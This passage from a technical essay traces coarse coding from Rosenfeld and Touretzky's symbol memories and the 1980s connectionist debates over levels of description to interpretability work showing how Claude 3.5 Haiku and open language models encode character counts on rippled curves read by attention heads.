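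They calculated the risk for a simpler memory in which each unit belongs to the pattern of each item with probability s. After k items have gone in, a given unit is still off with probability (1 − s)<sup>k</sup>. An item that nobody stored becomes a ghost unless at least one of its units is off. Any one unit belongs to the item's pattern and is off with probability s(1 − s)<sup>k</sup>. With N units and α possible items, the chance of at least one ghost is therefore about

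α (1 − s(1 − s)<sup>k</sup>)<sup>N</sup>.

The risk is lowest when s is 1/(k + 1). For 2,000 units and 15,625 items, it stays below 1 per cent until the memory holds more than 51 items. When Rosenfeld and Touretzky tested the actual system with random triples, the limit was 48. They concluded that building the fields from lists of letters reduces capacity only slightly. The reduction may be almost zero, because the limit of 51 assumes patterns of about 38 units. With the system's average of 28, the formula gives a risk of about 1 per cent at 48 triples.

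When k is large, the formula simplifies to α = risk × e<sup>0.368N/k</sup>. Doubling the number of units therefore doubles how many items the memory can hold at once. Patterns of equal size allow many more possible items, because an unusually small pattern easily becomes a ghost and an unusually large one easily creates ghosts. With 600 units, 20 items in memory and a 1 per cent risk, the number of possible items rises from about 500 with patterns of varying size to about 11,000 with patterns of equal size.

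For comparison, Rosenfeld and Touretzky considered dividing the units into separate slots, each holding one item as a binary code together with a copy whose bits are flipped, so that no item's code contains another's. With 600 units and 20 slots, this allows 32,768 possible items and no ghosts. However, an item has a different pattern in each slot, so a later unit would have to examine all 20 slots to find it.

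None of these formulas contains a distance. The accuracy of coarse coding for a dot depended on the radius of the zones, because a dot moves through a space in which some positions are near one another. In Rosenfeld and Touretzky's memories, two items can have similar patterns and nothing else in common, and similar patterns are undesirable because they make ghosts more likely. Touretzky used the same design in BoltzCONS, a network that stores stacks and trees. A conventional computer links the parts of a tree with numerical addresses, but Touretzky used unordered symbols as tags, so no tag comes between two others.

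### An order that the overlaps respect

Shuffling the labels shows the difference between the two kinds of code. Suppose we randomly reassign the hundred activation vectors of the eleven tent-shaped units to the counts from 1 to 100. Each count still has its own vector, so with exact activities the code is as precise as before. But no unit can now turn on only for counts above 60, because its weighted sum would have to rise and fall dozens of times along the curve. A small error that turns one vector into its neighbour now changes the count by 33 on average. The vectors still lie on the same curve, so they still encode a quantity, but that quantity is no longer the count. In a symbol memory with random patterns, the same shuffle makes no difference, because the new assignment is as random as the old one.

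Narrow tuning can hide an order that does exist. If each count from 1 to 100 had its own unit, any two activation vectors would be √2 apart, so 47 would be no nearer to 48 than to 90. A code with one unit for each letter of the alphabet has the same geometry. With the broad tents, 47 and 48 have almost the same vector, while 47 shares no active units with 90 or 100. Overlap with 47 therefore can't show which of 90 and 100 is nearer to it. The order comes from a chain of overlaps, from 47 to 60, 60 to 75, and 75 to 90.

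Overlaps can also reflect a distance when the code doesn't represent a continuous quantity. In the letter memory, two triples share about 5.8 active units on average if they differ in one position, 1.2 if they differ in two, and 0.25 if they differ in all three. The overlap therefore reflects how many letters match. But the 25 triples that differ only in their first letter are, on average, equally far from one another. Three distinct points on a line can't all be equally far apart, so not even three of these triples could be placed on a line that preserved their distances.

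Hinton and colleagues' account of generalisation is a similar case. They imagined a network in which the patterns for chimpanzees, gorillas and gibbons share one part that represents apes in general and differ in another. If the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the changed weights also make it predict, less strongly, that gorillas do. These overlaps follow a branching classification of types and subtypes, and no single quantity increases from gibbon to gorilla. Rumelhart and McClelland's model of how children learn English verbs also had broad units, each responding to a combination of phonetic features in three successive sounds. Because words that sound alike had overlapping patterns, the model could generalise to verbs it hadn't been trained on. Rosenfeld and Touretzky contrast its units with those of the letter memory, since a single active unit in the verb model gives useful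 information about the sounds.

A coarse code therefore encodes a continuous variable only if we can arrange the items along a line, a ring or a surface so that the overlap between patterns shrinks as the items get farther apart. The arrangement must have no gaps, so that a chain of overlapping patterns connects any two items. The counts meet this condition in small steps and the angles in steps as small as we like, but the letter triples don't meet it.

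Even then, the patterns don't show what the variable is. The circle that set A traces could equally well represent a direction, a hue or a time of day. To find out which, we have to compare the vectors with the inputs that produced them.

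## What did connectionists and their critics say about levels of description?

Through the 1980s, connectionists and their critics argued about whether a network and a more abstract theory of the same behaviour could both be right. The debate was mostly about words, rules and concepts. Many of the arguments also apply to quantities such as a position or a count, but sometimes lead to a different conclusion.

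In a disclaimer near the start of their 1986 chapter, Hinton and colleagues wrote that it was wrong to treat distributed representations as an alternative to established schemes such as production systems and semantic networks, in which labelled links join nodes that stand for concepts. They saw distributed representations as one way of implementing these schemes in parallel hardware. Such an implementation has useful abilities that nobody has to program in, such as recalling a whole item from part of it, and a theorist who works with the abstract scheme could treat these as basic operations. The usual formalisms cannot easily express other abilities, such as applying many partly fitting rules at once, each to the degree that it is relevant. Hinton and colleagues suggested that these formalisms might capture only the coarse features of what the network does.

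For a quantity, the abstract scheme could be a record that holds the number 47, as in a conventional computer. The twelve units on the line can serve as this record. They also generalise, because what a later unit learns about 47 applies in part to 52. A theorist could add this ability to the record as a basic operation. The blurring of nearby values that are present together is harder to add, because it depends on how wide the fields are.

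### Broadbent's objection

One dispute about levels began with a model of memory. People who learn a category from examples often classify its *prototype*, the central case around which the examples vary, more accurately than the examples they have seen. Psychologists disagreed about whether memory stores such abstractions or only individual experiences. McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, described a network that combines the two ideas. Each experience slightly changes the weights among all the units in a module, and these changes add up. If the experiences have enough in common, the network behaves as though it had stored a prototype, although no unit stands for one. It can likewise behave as though it contained *logogens*, the detectors in the psychologist John Morton's theory that each collect evidence for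 one word.

The psychologist Donald Broadbent responded in *A question of levels* (1985). According to Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, he accepted that memory is probably distributed but considered this a fact about physiology, on which psychological evidence has no bearing. He relied on the vision researcher David Marr's three levels of description. At the *computational* level, a theory describes what a system computes and why. At the *algorithmic* level, it describes how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. At the *implementational* level, it describes the hardware. Broadbent used only the computational and implementational levels, and assigned psychology to the computational one.

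Rumelhart and McClelland answered that most psychological theories, including Morton's, belong to the algorithmic level, because they concern speed, errors and the difficulty of a task. They placed their own network at that level too, as a competitor to those theories. Broadbent had also argued that a localised store can compute anything a distributed system can. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that two sorting methods can produce the same sorted list, yet one can take far longer than the other on long lists. Two models can also predict the same data without one implementing the other. They may make different assumptions that happen to agree on the cases tested so far.

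This reply also matters for a quantity. A single unit whose activity is proportional to a count, a row of narrow units and a row of broad ones could all drive a later unit that turns on when the count is above 60. All three fit one computational-level theory, that the system compares a count with 60, but they correspond to competing theories at the algorithmic level, which an experimenter could test by adding noise or presenting two counts together. Describing a network as representing a continuous quantity doesn't imply that one unit's activity carries it, and only a one-unit code would conflict with broad detectors.

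### Compilers and physics

Some of Rumelhart and McClelland's colleagues compared a network to a program in assembly code, a low-level language close to the machine's own instructions. They compared a theory such as Morton's to a program in Pascal, a high-level language that a compiler translates into assembly code. If the two programs are equivalent, they argued, one might as well use the Pascal version, which is easier to read. Rumelhart and McClelland called this comparison very misleading, because the two programs are certain to match exactly only when a compiler has produced one from the other. A program written directly in assembly code may not correspond to any Pascal program. In their book the following year, Rumelhart and McClelland added that most of the brain's "programming" probably takes place at the lower level, so an exact higher-level equivalent is unlikely.

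The twelve on/off units leave a lot of room for a mismatch. They have 4,096 possible patterns of activity, but a single point on the line produces only fourteen of them, leaving aside points exactly at the edge of a field. If we define the fields in advance, we act as the compiler, and every pattern that occurs corresponds to a stretch of the line. This isn't guaranteed in a network that learns its own weights, or in a damaged one. If unit 4 fails while the point is at 47, units 3 and 5 are on and unit 4 is off, which fits no position on the line.

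Rumelhart and McClelland preferred a comparison with physics that their colleague Paul Smolensky had suggested. Newtonian mechanics and quantum theory make practically the same predictions about most everyday objects, and Newtonian mechanics is much easier to use. But it is only an approximation, and physicists know from its relation to quantum theory when it will fail. Rumelhart and McClelland thought that prototypes, rules and logogens were approximations of this kind. Anyone who takes logogens literally has to decide whether a word has one or three, but a network can have the functional equivalent of half a logogen. Similarly, a rule-based theory of language learning has to specify exactly when a child acquires a rule, whereas a network can have a partial one.

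Rumelhart and McClelland denied that their approach reduced psychology to physiology. Studying isolated carbon atoms would not reveal that diamonds are hard, but the way the atoms line up in a lattice explains it. Similarly, the precision with which coarse coding locates a point on a line comes from the overlap among the units' receptive fields, not from any single unit. They also gave a practical reason for theorising at the higher level: nobody can find out everything at once. They thought this justified theorising without full knowledge of the lower level, but not ignoring what is already known about it.

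### Smolensky's conceptual and subconceptual levels

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, developed this view into a set of hypotheses. At the *conceptual level*, theorists describe thinking in terms of symbols for the concepts people consciously use. At the *subconceptual level*, they describe the activities of units that respond to finer-grained features. He placed the subconceptual level between the conceptual and neural levels because his units lack many properties of real neurons. A conscious concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns.

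Smolensky's boldest hypothesis was that intuitive processes, such as perception and fluent speech, generally have a complete, formal and precise description only at the subconceptual level. He therefore rejected the idea that networks merely implement symbolic programs, since those programs would then already give a complete and exact account at the conceptual level. He expected symbolic accounts to do much better for deliberate rule-following. He explained that it matters which level is exact because one can predict behaviour while ignoring everything below the highest level that has an exact description.

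This gives a test for the continuous-variable description, which we can apply to the eleven tent-shaped units that encode a count. If there is one count and no noise, we can predict from the count alone whether the "more than 60" unit turns on. With noise, we also need the size of the error in the weighted sum, which depends on the individual weights. A description with a single count fails when there are two counts. If counts of 30 and 70 are present and each unit adds up the activities that the two would cause, the weights that normally recover the count give 100, which is neither count. The problem is visible in the units' activities, which add up to 4 instead of 2 and peak at both 30 and 70. So the count description is exact under some conditions, and the description in terms of graded units remains exact when those conditions fail.

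Smolensky also thought that moving between the levels changes the subject matter, as when physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules. He gave the example of a cup of coffee, whose pattern might include units for hot liquid, a burnt odour and brown liquid touching porcelain, but none for coffee itself. If we subtract the pattern for an empty cup, we get a pattern for coffee, but only for coffee in the context of a cup. Starting from a can of coffee would give a different one. By contrast, a broad detector on the line concerns the same thing as the whole population, since "between 30 and 60" and "47" both describe a position. Going from detectors to the variable is therefore a much smaller step than going from hot liquid and burnt odour to coffee, at least for someone who knows the detectors' fields.

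Smolensky also expected the lower level to be continuous. All-or-none rules and firm categories would emerge at the higher level, and on/off units were a convenient simplification. Coarse coding seems to reverse this, with a fixed number of detectors at the lower level and a continuous quantity at the higher one. Graded units do have continuous activities, as Smolensky wanted, but there are still exactly twelve of them on the line, each with its own field. The discrete-property description is discrete because it lists a fixed number of properties, whether or not the activities are all-or-none. The awkward question of how many logogens a word has also moves to the lower level, where one has to say how many detectors there are for a position. The higher-level description has only a single quantity.

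### "Mere implementation"

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, made the best-known case against connectionism as a theory of the mind. They noted that connectionists and "Classical" theorists, who model thinking on symbol processing, both believe in mental representations, but only the Classical theorists hold that these representations have parts that combine by rules, as words do in a sentence. They thought this structure explained *systematicity*, such as the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

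This leaves connectionists with a dilemma. If a network's representations lack combinatorial structure, the network doesn't explain systematicity. If they have this structure, the network merely implements a Classical system, so it tells us about the hardware, not the mind. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) mentions several networks that their designers or others had presented as answers to this challenge, and concludes that it was generally unclear whether they succeeded.

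The dilemma has little force for a single count. The numeral 47 has parts, and anyone who can write it can also write 74. In the coarse code, no part of the pattern stands for "four tens", and 49 and 50 have almost the same pattern although their numerals share no digit. The network can represent both 47 and 74 because its fields cover both. The dilemma has more force when a relation connects two counts. "47 is less than 60" and "60 is less than 47" involve the same counts, so one population that encodes both can't distinguish the two statements. For facts such as "chimpanzees like onions", Hinton and colleagues proposed a separate module for each role, one for the agent and one for what the agent acts on. Two counts would need a module each, or units that respond to combinations. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the modules are just the slots of a Classical structure.

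A record of the count that holds both 47 and 52 keeps them apart as easily as it keeps 47 and 90 apart, but a population of detectors with broad fields has more trouble separating the closer pair. The widths of the detectors therefore affect behaviour. If the network merely implemented the record, the two descriptions would be compatible, and the detectors would matter as little to psychology as transistors do to a spreadsheet user. Rumelhart and McClelland made a similar complaint about ACT*, John Anderson's theory of thinking as the application of production rules. It assumed that a system could match many rules containing variables at the same time, so it had no principled explanation for the interference people show when they process several patterns at once.

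### Does the word "distributed" settle anything?

Fodor and Pylyshyn also denied that "sub-conceptual" features favour either side, since Classical theorists can break concepts down into features too. The philosopher Andy Clark conceded much the same point in *Superpositional connectionism* (1993). An ordinary database could store the twelve properties on the line as twelve yes/no columns. Clark thought distributed connectionism was distinctive because of *superposition*, in which the same resources store several things at once.

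In his thesis, *Distributed Representation*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder observed that many debates about connectionism depended on what distribution is, yet nobody had answered that question generally and systematically. He concluded that the essence of distribution is superposition, the representation of several contents by the same resources. By this standard the activities on the line are only partly distributed. Unit 4 is on for both 47 and 52, but when only one point is present, the population represents only that point. The outgoing weights are more clearly distributed. For example, the weight from the count unit centred on 70 affects a later unit's response to every count from 51 to 89.

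*Distributed vs. local representation* lists another candidate definition, equipotentiality, which roughly means that each large enough part of a pattern can represent the whole item. The three cosine-tuned units that trace a circle come close, since any two of them determine the angle. The units on the line don't, because when the point is at 47, we can tell from units 8 to 12 only that it isn't near them. So coarse coding is distributed in Hinton's many-to-many sense but only partly fits the other definitions. None of these definitions depends on whether the things represented form a continuous range. For example, Rosenfeld and Touretzky's letter memory superposes its items more thoroughly than the line does, though it doesn't encode a quantity.

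### Four meanings of "compatible"

Calling the detectors and the continuous variable compatible levels of description could mean that they are two notations for the same information, that the detectors realise the variable, that one description approximates the other, or that the two are used to answer different questions. Coarse coding fits some of these meanings better than others.

The descriptions of a coarse code contain different information, unlike the decimal numeral 47 and the binary numeral 101111, which we can convert into each other without loss. We can't infer from the position 47 alone that there are twelve units with fields 30 wide, and the list of active on/off units only places the position between 40 and 50. Graded activities determine the position only if we also know the tuning curves, which the geometry of the patterns generally doesn't determine.

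*Realisation* fits well when there is one value within the range of the fields. The detectors then make it true that the network encodes a position, and neither description needs correcting. But realisation requires both an orderly match between patterns and positions and that the rest of the network use that order. If every later unit treated the fourteen patterns as unrelated symbols, an observer could still translate each pattern into a stretch of the line, but nothing the network did would depend on which positions were close together.

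*Approximation* covers cases in which the simple description of a position breaks down. On the line, two points more than 30 apart never activate the same unit, so we can describe the population as encoding two positions. If they are closer, this description becomes less reliable. We can roughly predict when this will happen from Hinton and colleagues' rule of thumb that fields should be about as wide as the spacing between items. The detectors can also be the rougher description. A list of the properties present is the same for 47 and 49, although the graded activities encode different positions. The lower-level description is therefore not always the more accurate one, although it was in Rumelhart and McClelland's examples.

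Marr's scheme encourages the idea that different questions need different levels of description. The count explains why the "more than 60" unit turns on at 61 but not at 59. To explain what happens when the detector centred on 70 fails, we need to look at the detectors. At a count of 61, the failure lowers the weighted sum from 0.15 to −0.40, and the "more than 60" unit doesn't turn on until the count passes 65. A later unit that turns on above 20 works as before, even though it also receives input from the failed detector. The count alone doesn't predict either result.

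The work is hard to divide cleanly between levels, though. Rumelhart and McClelland insisted that levels constrain one another. For example, they considered an algorithm implausible if it had to store more separate events than the brain has synapses. Similarly, the widths of the detectors limit which functions of the count a later unit can compute, which is why none could pick out the odd counts. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, thought the standard three-way distinction was promising but misleading. For coarse coding, at least, we can't first work out what a circuit computes and then treat the tuning as a detail.

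### Does each broad unit stand for its favourite value?

Some psychologists defend local representation and would resist the realisation account by treating the individual units as the representations. Unit 4, which has a tent-shaped tuning curve, responds most strongly at 45. On a localist reading, it is a detector for 45 that responds less strongly to similar values. The network would then contain twelve representations of twelve positions, and the value 47 would be our summary of how strongly each one is active. The population vector seems to support this reading, because each neuron adds an arrow along its own preferred direction.

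Jeffrey Bowers gave localists one of their main arguments in *On the Biological Plausibility of Grandmother Cells* (2009), where he claimed that critics of local coding misunderstand how local models behave. In such a model, a unit for one word also becomes partly active for similar words, so recording a neuron that responds to several related things doesn't refute local coding. McClelland and Rumelhart's own earlier model of word perception worked like this. It had one detector for each word, and its apparent knowledge of spelling rules came from many partly active detectors. Bowers classed coarse coding as a distributed scheme, so he was not claiming that every broadly tuned unit is local.

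Breadth of response can't decide the matter, but other facts about coarse codes count against the localist reading. An on/off unit with a field from 30 to 60 responds equally throughout it, so there is no single value it responds to most strongly. A graded unit does have such a value, but it may be least informative there, because a bell-shaped curve is flat at its peak. Later units also don't have to treat activity in a unit centred on 45 as evidence for 45. The "more than 60" unit gives the same weight of −1 to the count units centred on 20, 30 and 40, and in effect uses all of them as evidence that the count is low.

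David Plaut and James McClelland replied to Bowers in 2010 that localists have trouble specifying which set of things a unit represents. For words, a dictionary at least suggests a list. A line has infinitely many positions, and nothing about it singles out 15, 25 and 35 as the ones that should have units. Shifting every field by three steps would change every unit's preferred position but leave the network almost as accurate. Each unit does have a preferred position, and knowing it is often useful to an experimenter, but a network that used only the preferred position of its most active unit could give only twelve answers.

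### Neurons or populations?

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute. Horace Barlow argued in 1972 that perception depends on the activity of a few highly selective neurons. Donald Hebb had earlier proposed the *cell assembly*, a group of neurons that become active together. Howard Eichenbaum, in *Barlow versus Hebb* (2018), asked when it would be time to abandon feature detectors and adopt the cell assembly as the unit of cognition.

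David Barack and John Krakauer drew a sharper contrast between two kinds of explanation in *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021). The view they named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington explains cognition by specific neurons and the connections among them. The view they named after the physicist John Hopfield explains it by representational spaces and the movements within them or transformations between them, which populations of neurons implement. Barack and Krakauer favoured the Hopfieldian view and regarded details about which neurons connect to which as secondary explanations, though they did not deny that individual neurons matter.

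This view divides the work of explanation between levels and ranks them, and coarse coding supports the division better than the ranking. The position of an activation vector on a curve explains why a network treats 47 and 48 alike, which no single tuning curve does. But when one of the four idealised neurons that signal the direction of an arm movement was missing, the estimate moved from 30° to 49°. A Hopfieldian can describe this as a shift in the representational space, but explaining why the shift is towards 90° requires knowing which neuron was lost. Barack and Krakauer could answer that explaining the effects of damage is a different task from explaining cognition. The disagreement would then be about which questions a theory of cognition has to answer, and the geometry of the code doesn't settle that.

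## Do language models encode quantities in this way?

Neuroscientists can record only some of a brain's neurons, which makes the dispute between the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views hard to settle. In an artificial network, researchers can measure and change the activity of any unit. Although nobody designed these networks to use coarse coding, researchers have found families of broadly tuned detectors that jointly encode a continuous quantity, first in an image classifier and later in language models.

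### Curve detectors in an image classifier

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied ten curve-sensitive units in an early layer of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. It tested the units on photographs and on drawings of curves with controlled orientation and radius. Each unit responds most strongly to one orientation, and its activity falls gradually, in a roughly bell-shaped tuning curve, to about zero some 45 degrees away. As the curve turns, one unit's activity fades and another's rises. Colour, brightness and texture make little difference.

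These detectors are the network's own units, as in the scheme of Hinton and colleagues, but the family has two large gaps and some smaller ones in the orientations it covers. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied a sparse autoencoder to the network and found further curve detectors that could not be seen by examining one unit at a time. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) describes the original units as encoding a continuous variable, the orientation of a curve. It treats orientation as a "tuning dimension", a path through activation space along which one attribute of the image changes.

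### Predicting where a line ends

A language model receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, each identified by a number. At every token, each layer in turn adds to an activation vector, and the model uses the result to predict the next token. Much of the text that models learn from, such as emails and source code, has lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict the line breaks, a model needs the number of characters in the line so far, the width of the lines and the length of the next word, none of which appears explicitly in the input.

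Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, performs this task. In their main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it, so it belongs on a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits. They also wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the line breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

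They learned a dictionary of ten million features with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, then traced which features led the model to predict a line break. Features for the current character count and for the width of the previous line together activate features for the number of characters remaining. These combine with features for the planned next word to activate features that predict a line break.

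### Ten features and a curve

Ten features in the early layers respond to the character count, which ran from 1 to 150 in the test data. Each is active over one range of counts, such as roughly 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and for most counts about two are active. The ranges widen as the count grows, much like the tuning of neurons that respond to number in animals and people.

More simply, one direction in the activation space might encode the count, with the vector moving steadily along a straight line as the count rises. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activities whose weights they fitted to predict the count. The probe accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variation in the count (R² = 0.985), which would mean a typical error of about five characters if the counts were evenly spread from 1 to 150.

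But a good fit doesn't show that the vectors lie on a line. A weighted sum also recovered the count from the eleven tent-shaped units, whose activation vectors trace a bent curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's activation vectors for each of the 150 counts. If these averages lay on a straight line, one dimension would capture all their variation. The researchers needed six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of it, and within those six the averages formed a twisting curve. Rebuilding the vectors from the ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

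They also checked that the model uses this six-dimensional subspace. They first set the activation vectors' coordinates in it to zero at one early layer. This made Haiku's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, and only there. For comparison, they also removed a random subspace of the same size.

A second experiment changed the apparent count at the end of the aluminum example. In three neighbouring layers, it subtracted the average vector for the true count from the vectors for the last two words and added the average vector for a different count. Making this change only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku predicted a line break, so the model uses the count held in this subspace. The result doesn't show whether the features or the curve is the better description, because the ten features reproduce almost the same curve.

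### Why the curve has ripples

A count takes only one number to specify, but using six dimensions helps avoid two problems with placing counts along a straight line. First, neighbouring counts must be spaced widely enough to remain distinct despite noise. If the count of 1 lay one step from the origin, the count of 150 would lie 150 steps away, and very long activation vectors cause trouble in a language model. Second, the model's layers rescale activation vectors to a standard length, so only direction distinguishes them, and points along a straight line can differ in direction by at most half a turn.

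At the other extreme, giving each count its own direction at right angles to all the others would use 150 dimensions and would not show which counts are close together.

Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, analysed the vector lengths and storage needed for counting in a minimal model with one attention layer. When its attention weights add up to one, as in standard language models, a single weighted sum can give the right count only if the vectors involved get longer in proportion to the highest count, L. With rescaling that includes learned adjustments, their length must grow in proportion to L<sup>3/4</sup> instead. Rescaling bends the line of counts into an arc, so the count becomes an angle. A readout with a separate output vector for each count avoids the growth in length, but it has to store L vectors. Haiku's ten features lie between one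 weighted sum and 150 separate detectors.

A few extra dimensions can make counts on a curve easier to tell apart. Suppose 180 counts lie evenly around a circle, two degrees apart. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Counts that differ by 15 have a cosine of 0.87, so they are hard to tell apart. Suppose each count also has a position on a second circle, where neighbouring counts are four degrees apart, and on a third, where they are six degrees apart. Each circle uses two dimensions, so each count now has six coordinates. The cosine between counts that differ by 15 drops to 0.46.

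The drawback is that similarity no longer falls steadily with distance. For counts about 37 apart the cosine is −0.44, but at 60 apart it is back to about 0, and then it falls again. Gurnee and colleagues found such rebounds in Haiku and call them "ringing". The curve ripples because it is long and folds back towards itself to fit in a small space. It is close to a combination of circles like these. Circles explained at most 10 per cent less of the variance than the best possible choice of the same number of dimensions, even though they can't reproduce the widening of the ranges.

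The same ripples appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. In three dimensions the points settled into a curve like the seam of a baseball. Other researchers had found curves of this shape in language models for the hues of colours, the dates of the year and the years of the twentieth century, and Gorton had seen ripples among the curve detectors in InceptionV1. The simulation shows that a rippled curve fits many distinguishable values into few dimensions. This plausibly explains why trained models contain such curves, though a simulation can't show that training produces them for that reason.

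### Comparing the count with the line width

Haiku uses attention heads to compare the character count with the line width and compute how many characters remain. At each token, a head computes a *query* vector from that token's activation vector and a *key* vector from the activation vector of each earlier token. The head multiplies the query and each key coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products to get a score. The higher the score, the more information the head copies from the earlier token to the current one.

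Haiku stores a line's width at the line-break token that ends it, on a curve much like the one for the character count. The two curves are only weakly aligned in the activation vectors. Gurnee and colleagues found that the cosine between the directions for a count and a width is highest when the two numbers are equal, and is only about 0.25 even then. Certain attention heads, which they call boundary heads, rotate the curves so that each count aligns with a slightly larger width, with a cosine close to 1. These heads therefore attend strongly to the previous line break when only a few characters remain in the line, whatever its width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no alignment.

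A head could create an offset of five characters by rotating the three circles by 10, 20 and 30 degrees. A count of 45 would then line up with a width of 50, and a count of 85 with a width of 90. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the head could do little more than multiply the count by the width. A count of 45 on a line of 50 and a count of 25 on a line of 90 both give 2,250, but 5 characters remain in the first case and 65 in the second.

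Pouget and Sejnowski's model of the parietal cortex solved a similar problem with 121 units, each of which multiplied two signals. Haiku does the multiplication in the attention score, so it doesn't need a unit for every pairing of count and width.

### Heads that divide up the range

One boundary head can't measure the remaining space by itself because, like a single tent-shaped unit, it can respond about equally to two different amounts. Gurnee and colleagues examined three boundary heads in one layer, and the first gives about the same output for 5 characters remaining as for 17.

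The three heads have different offsets, and their outputs vary most over different distances from the end of the line: 0 to 10 and 15 to 20 characters for the first head, 10 to 20 for the second, and 5 to 15 for the third. Each output moves back and forth almost along a single direction. Their sum traces a curve in two dimensions on which the possible distances are evenly spaced, so it represents distance precisely across the whole range. As with the count, removing this two-dimensional subspace damaged the prediction of line breaks in particular, and replacing the vector with the average one for another distance changed the prediction.

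Heads also divide up the counting. Each counting head attends only to the line break for the first few tokens after it, then spreads its attention over several recent tokens, and different heads switch at different points. One head switches after about four tokens. Before the switch, it pushes the estimate towards counts of 5 to 20. Afterwards, it pushes the estimate towards 40, with a correction up or down if the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. Each head in the first layer contributes roughly a straight line, and the curve appears only in their sum. Estimates from five of these heads reached an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reached 0.97.

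Gurnee and colleagues used this understanding of the heads to build what they call a visual illusion. Programmers' records of changes to files use the characters @@ as a marker, after which a line count may have to restart. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to @@. Inserting @@ into the aluminum example disrupted Haiku's prediction of a line break. Most of 180 other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive pairs tended to be ones that appear in code and also drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break.

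Dictionary features might be a product of the researchers' method, but attention heads are parts of the model itself. Here the heads have overlapping ranges and give a precise value only together. They are not dedicated detectors, though. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined one of the heads that compute line width in Haiku and found that it also does two unrelated things in ordinary text. It links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, and it links the pieces of long words.

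Late in the model, the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word lie in subspaces at right angles to each other. Each ranges over only about 15 values there, and their curves bend only moderately, so a weighted sum is enough to separate words that fit from words that don't, without further comparison of the curves. Gurnee and colleagues tested such a sum on real text. Given one place where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, the sum ranks the pair correctly 91 per cent of the time.

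### How close is this to the 1986 scheme?

Hinton and colleagues' case for wide fields doesn't apply to a character count, because the gain they calculated appears only for quantities with two or more dimensions, and a count has one. Haiku's code is limited by the number of dimensions of activation space it occupies. Narrower ranges would make the count more precise if the noise stayed the same, but they would also make the curve bend more sharply, which requires more dimensions or stronger ringing. Haiku's code moves towards narrower ranges from layer to layer, as the similarity between neighbouring counts becomes more sharply peaked and the ringing grows.

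The features' activity is graded, as in the example with tents. Ten on/off detectors, each with a single range, could change state at most twenty times between 1 and 150, so together they could divide the counts into about 21 stretches of seven characters. The relative strengths of two neighbouring graded features can place a count within such a stretch, which is how ten features can reproduce the averages for all 150 counts. Individual tokens are noisier than averages. When Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes, one for each count, the typical error at an early layer was five characters.

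The ranges overlap, but unlike the fields in the 1986 examples, they differ in size. They widen as the count grows, so long counts should be less precise than short ones. The problem of crowded items hardly arises, because the model keeps different quantities apart. It stores the count at the current token and the line width at an earlier one, and the two numbers it combines at the end of the calculation occupy separate subspaces. This resembles the separate modules that Hinton and colleagues proposed for the different roles in a fact.

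Haiku's count features differ most from the 1986 scheme in how later components read them. In the 1986 scheme, each active unit affects later units through the weights on its own connections. Haiku's features have no such connections. Its attention heads act on the whole activation vector, and researchers calculate afterwards how strongly one feature influences another through a head. The effect on a later component is still a sum of contributions from several broad detectors, and nearby counts still have similar effects, but the model never has to compute the features' activities to use the count.

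### Other language models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the study on open-weight models, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. Size didn't determine whether a model had learned the task. GPT-2 XL predicted 20 per cent of the line breaks, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64 per cent. T-Tech attributes the gap to differences in training data.

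| Model | R² of the best linear probe | Variance of the averages in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 0.36 | 79% |

In the models that do the task, the counts lie in order along a smooth curve, while GPT-2, which mostly fails at it, has a less orderly curve. A linear probe works poorly on Gemma 3 4B, although every model in its family predicted at least 64 per cent of the line breaks, so a straight-line fit can be a poor guide to how well a model tracks its position. The curves are simpler than Haiku's, with most of the variation in three dimensions instead of six, and the strongest signal appeared in later layers than in Haiku.

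T-Tech also examined dictionary features in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2. Many of the features that varied most with position had hill-shaped tuning curves. One in Llama peaked near 62 characters and one in Gemma near 69. In each model, the peaks of the top twenty features were spread over almost the whole line. In Llama and Gemma, the subspace these features span contained nearly the whole curve. T-Tech didn't intervene on the models, so its results show where position information is present but not whether the models use it.

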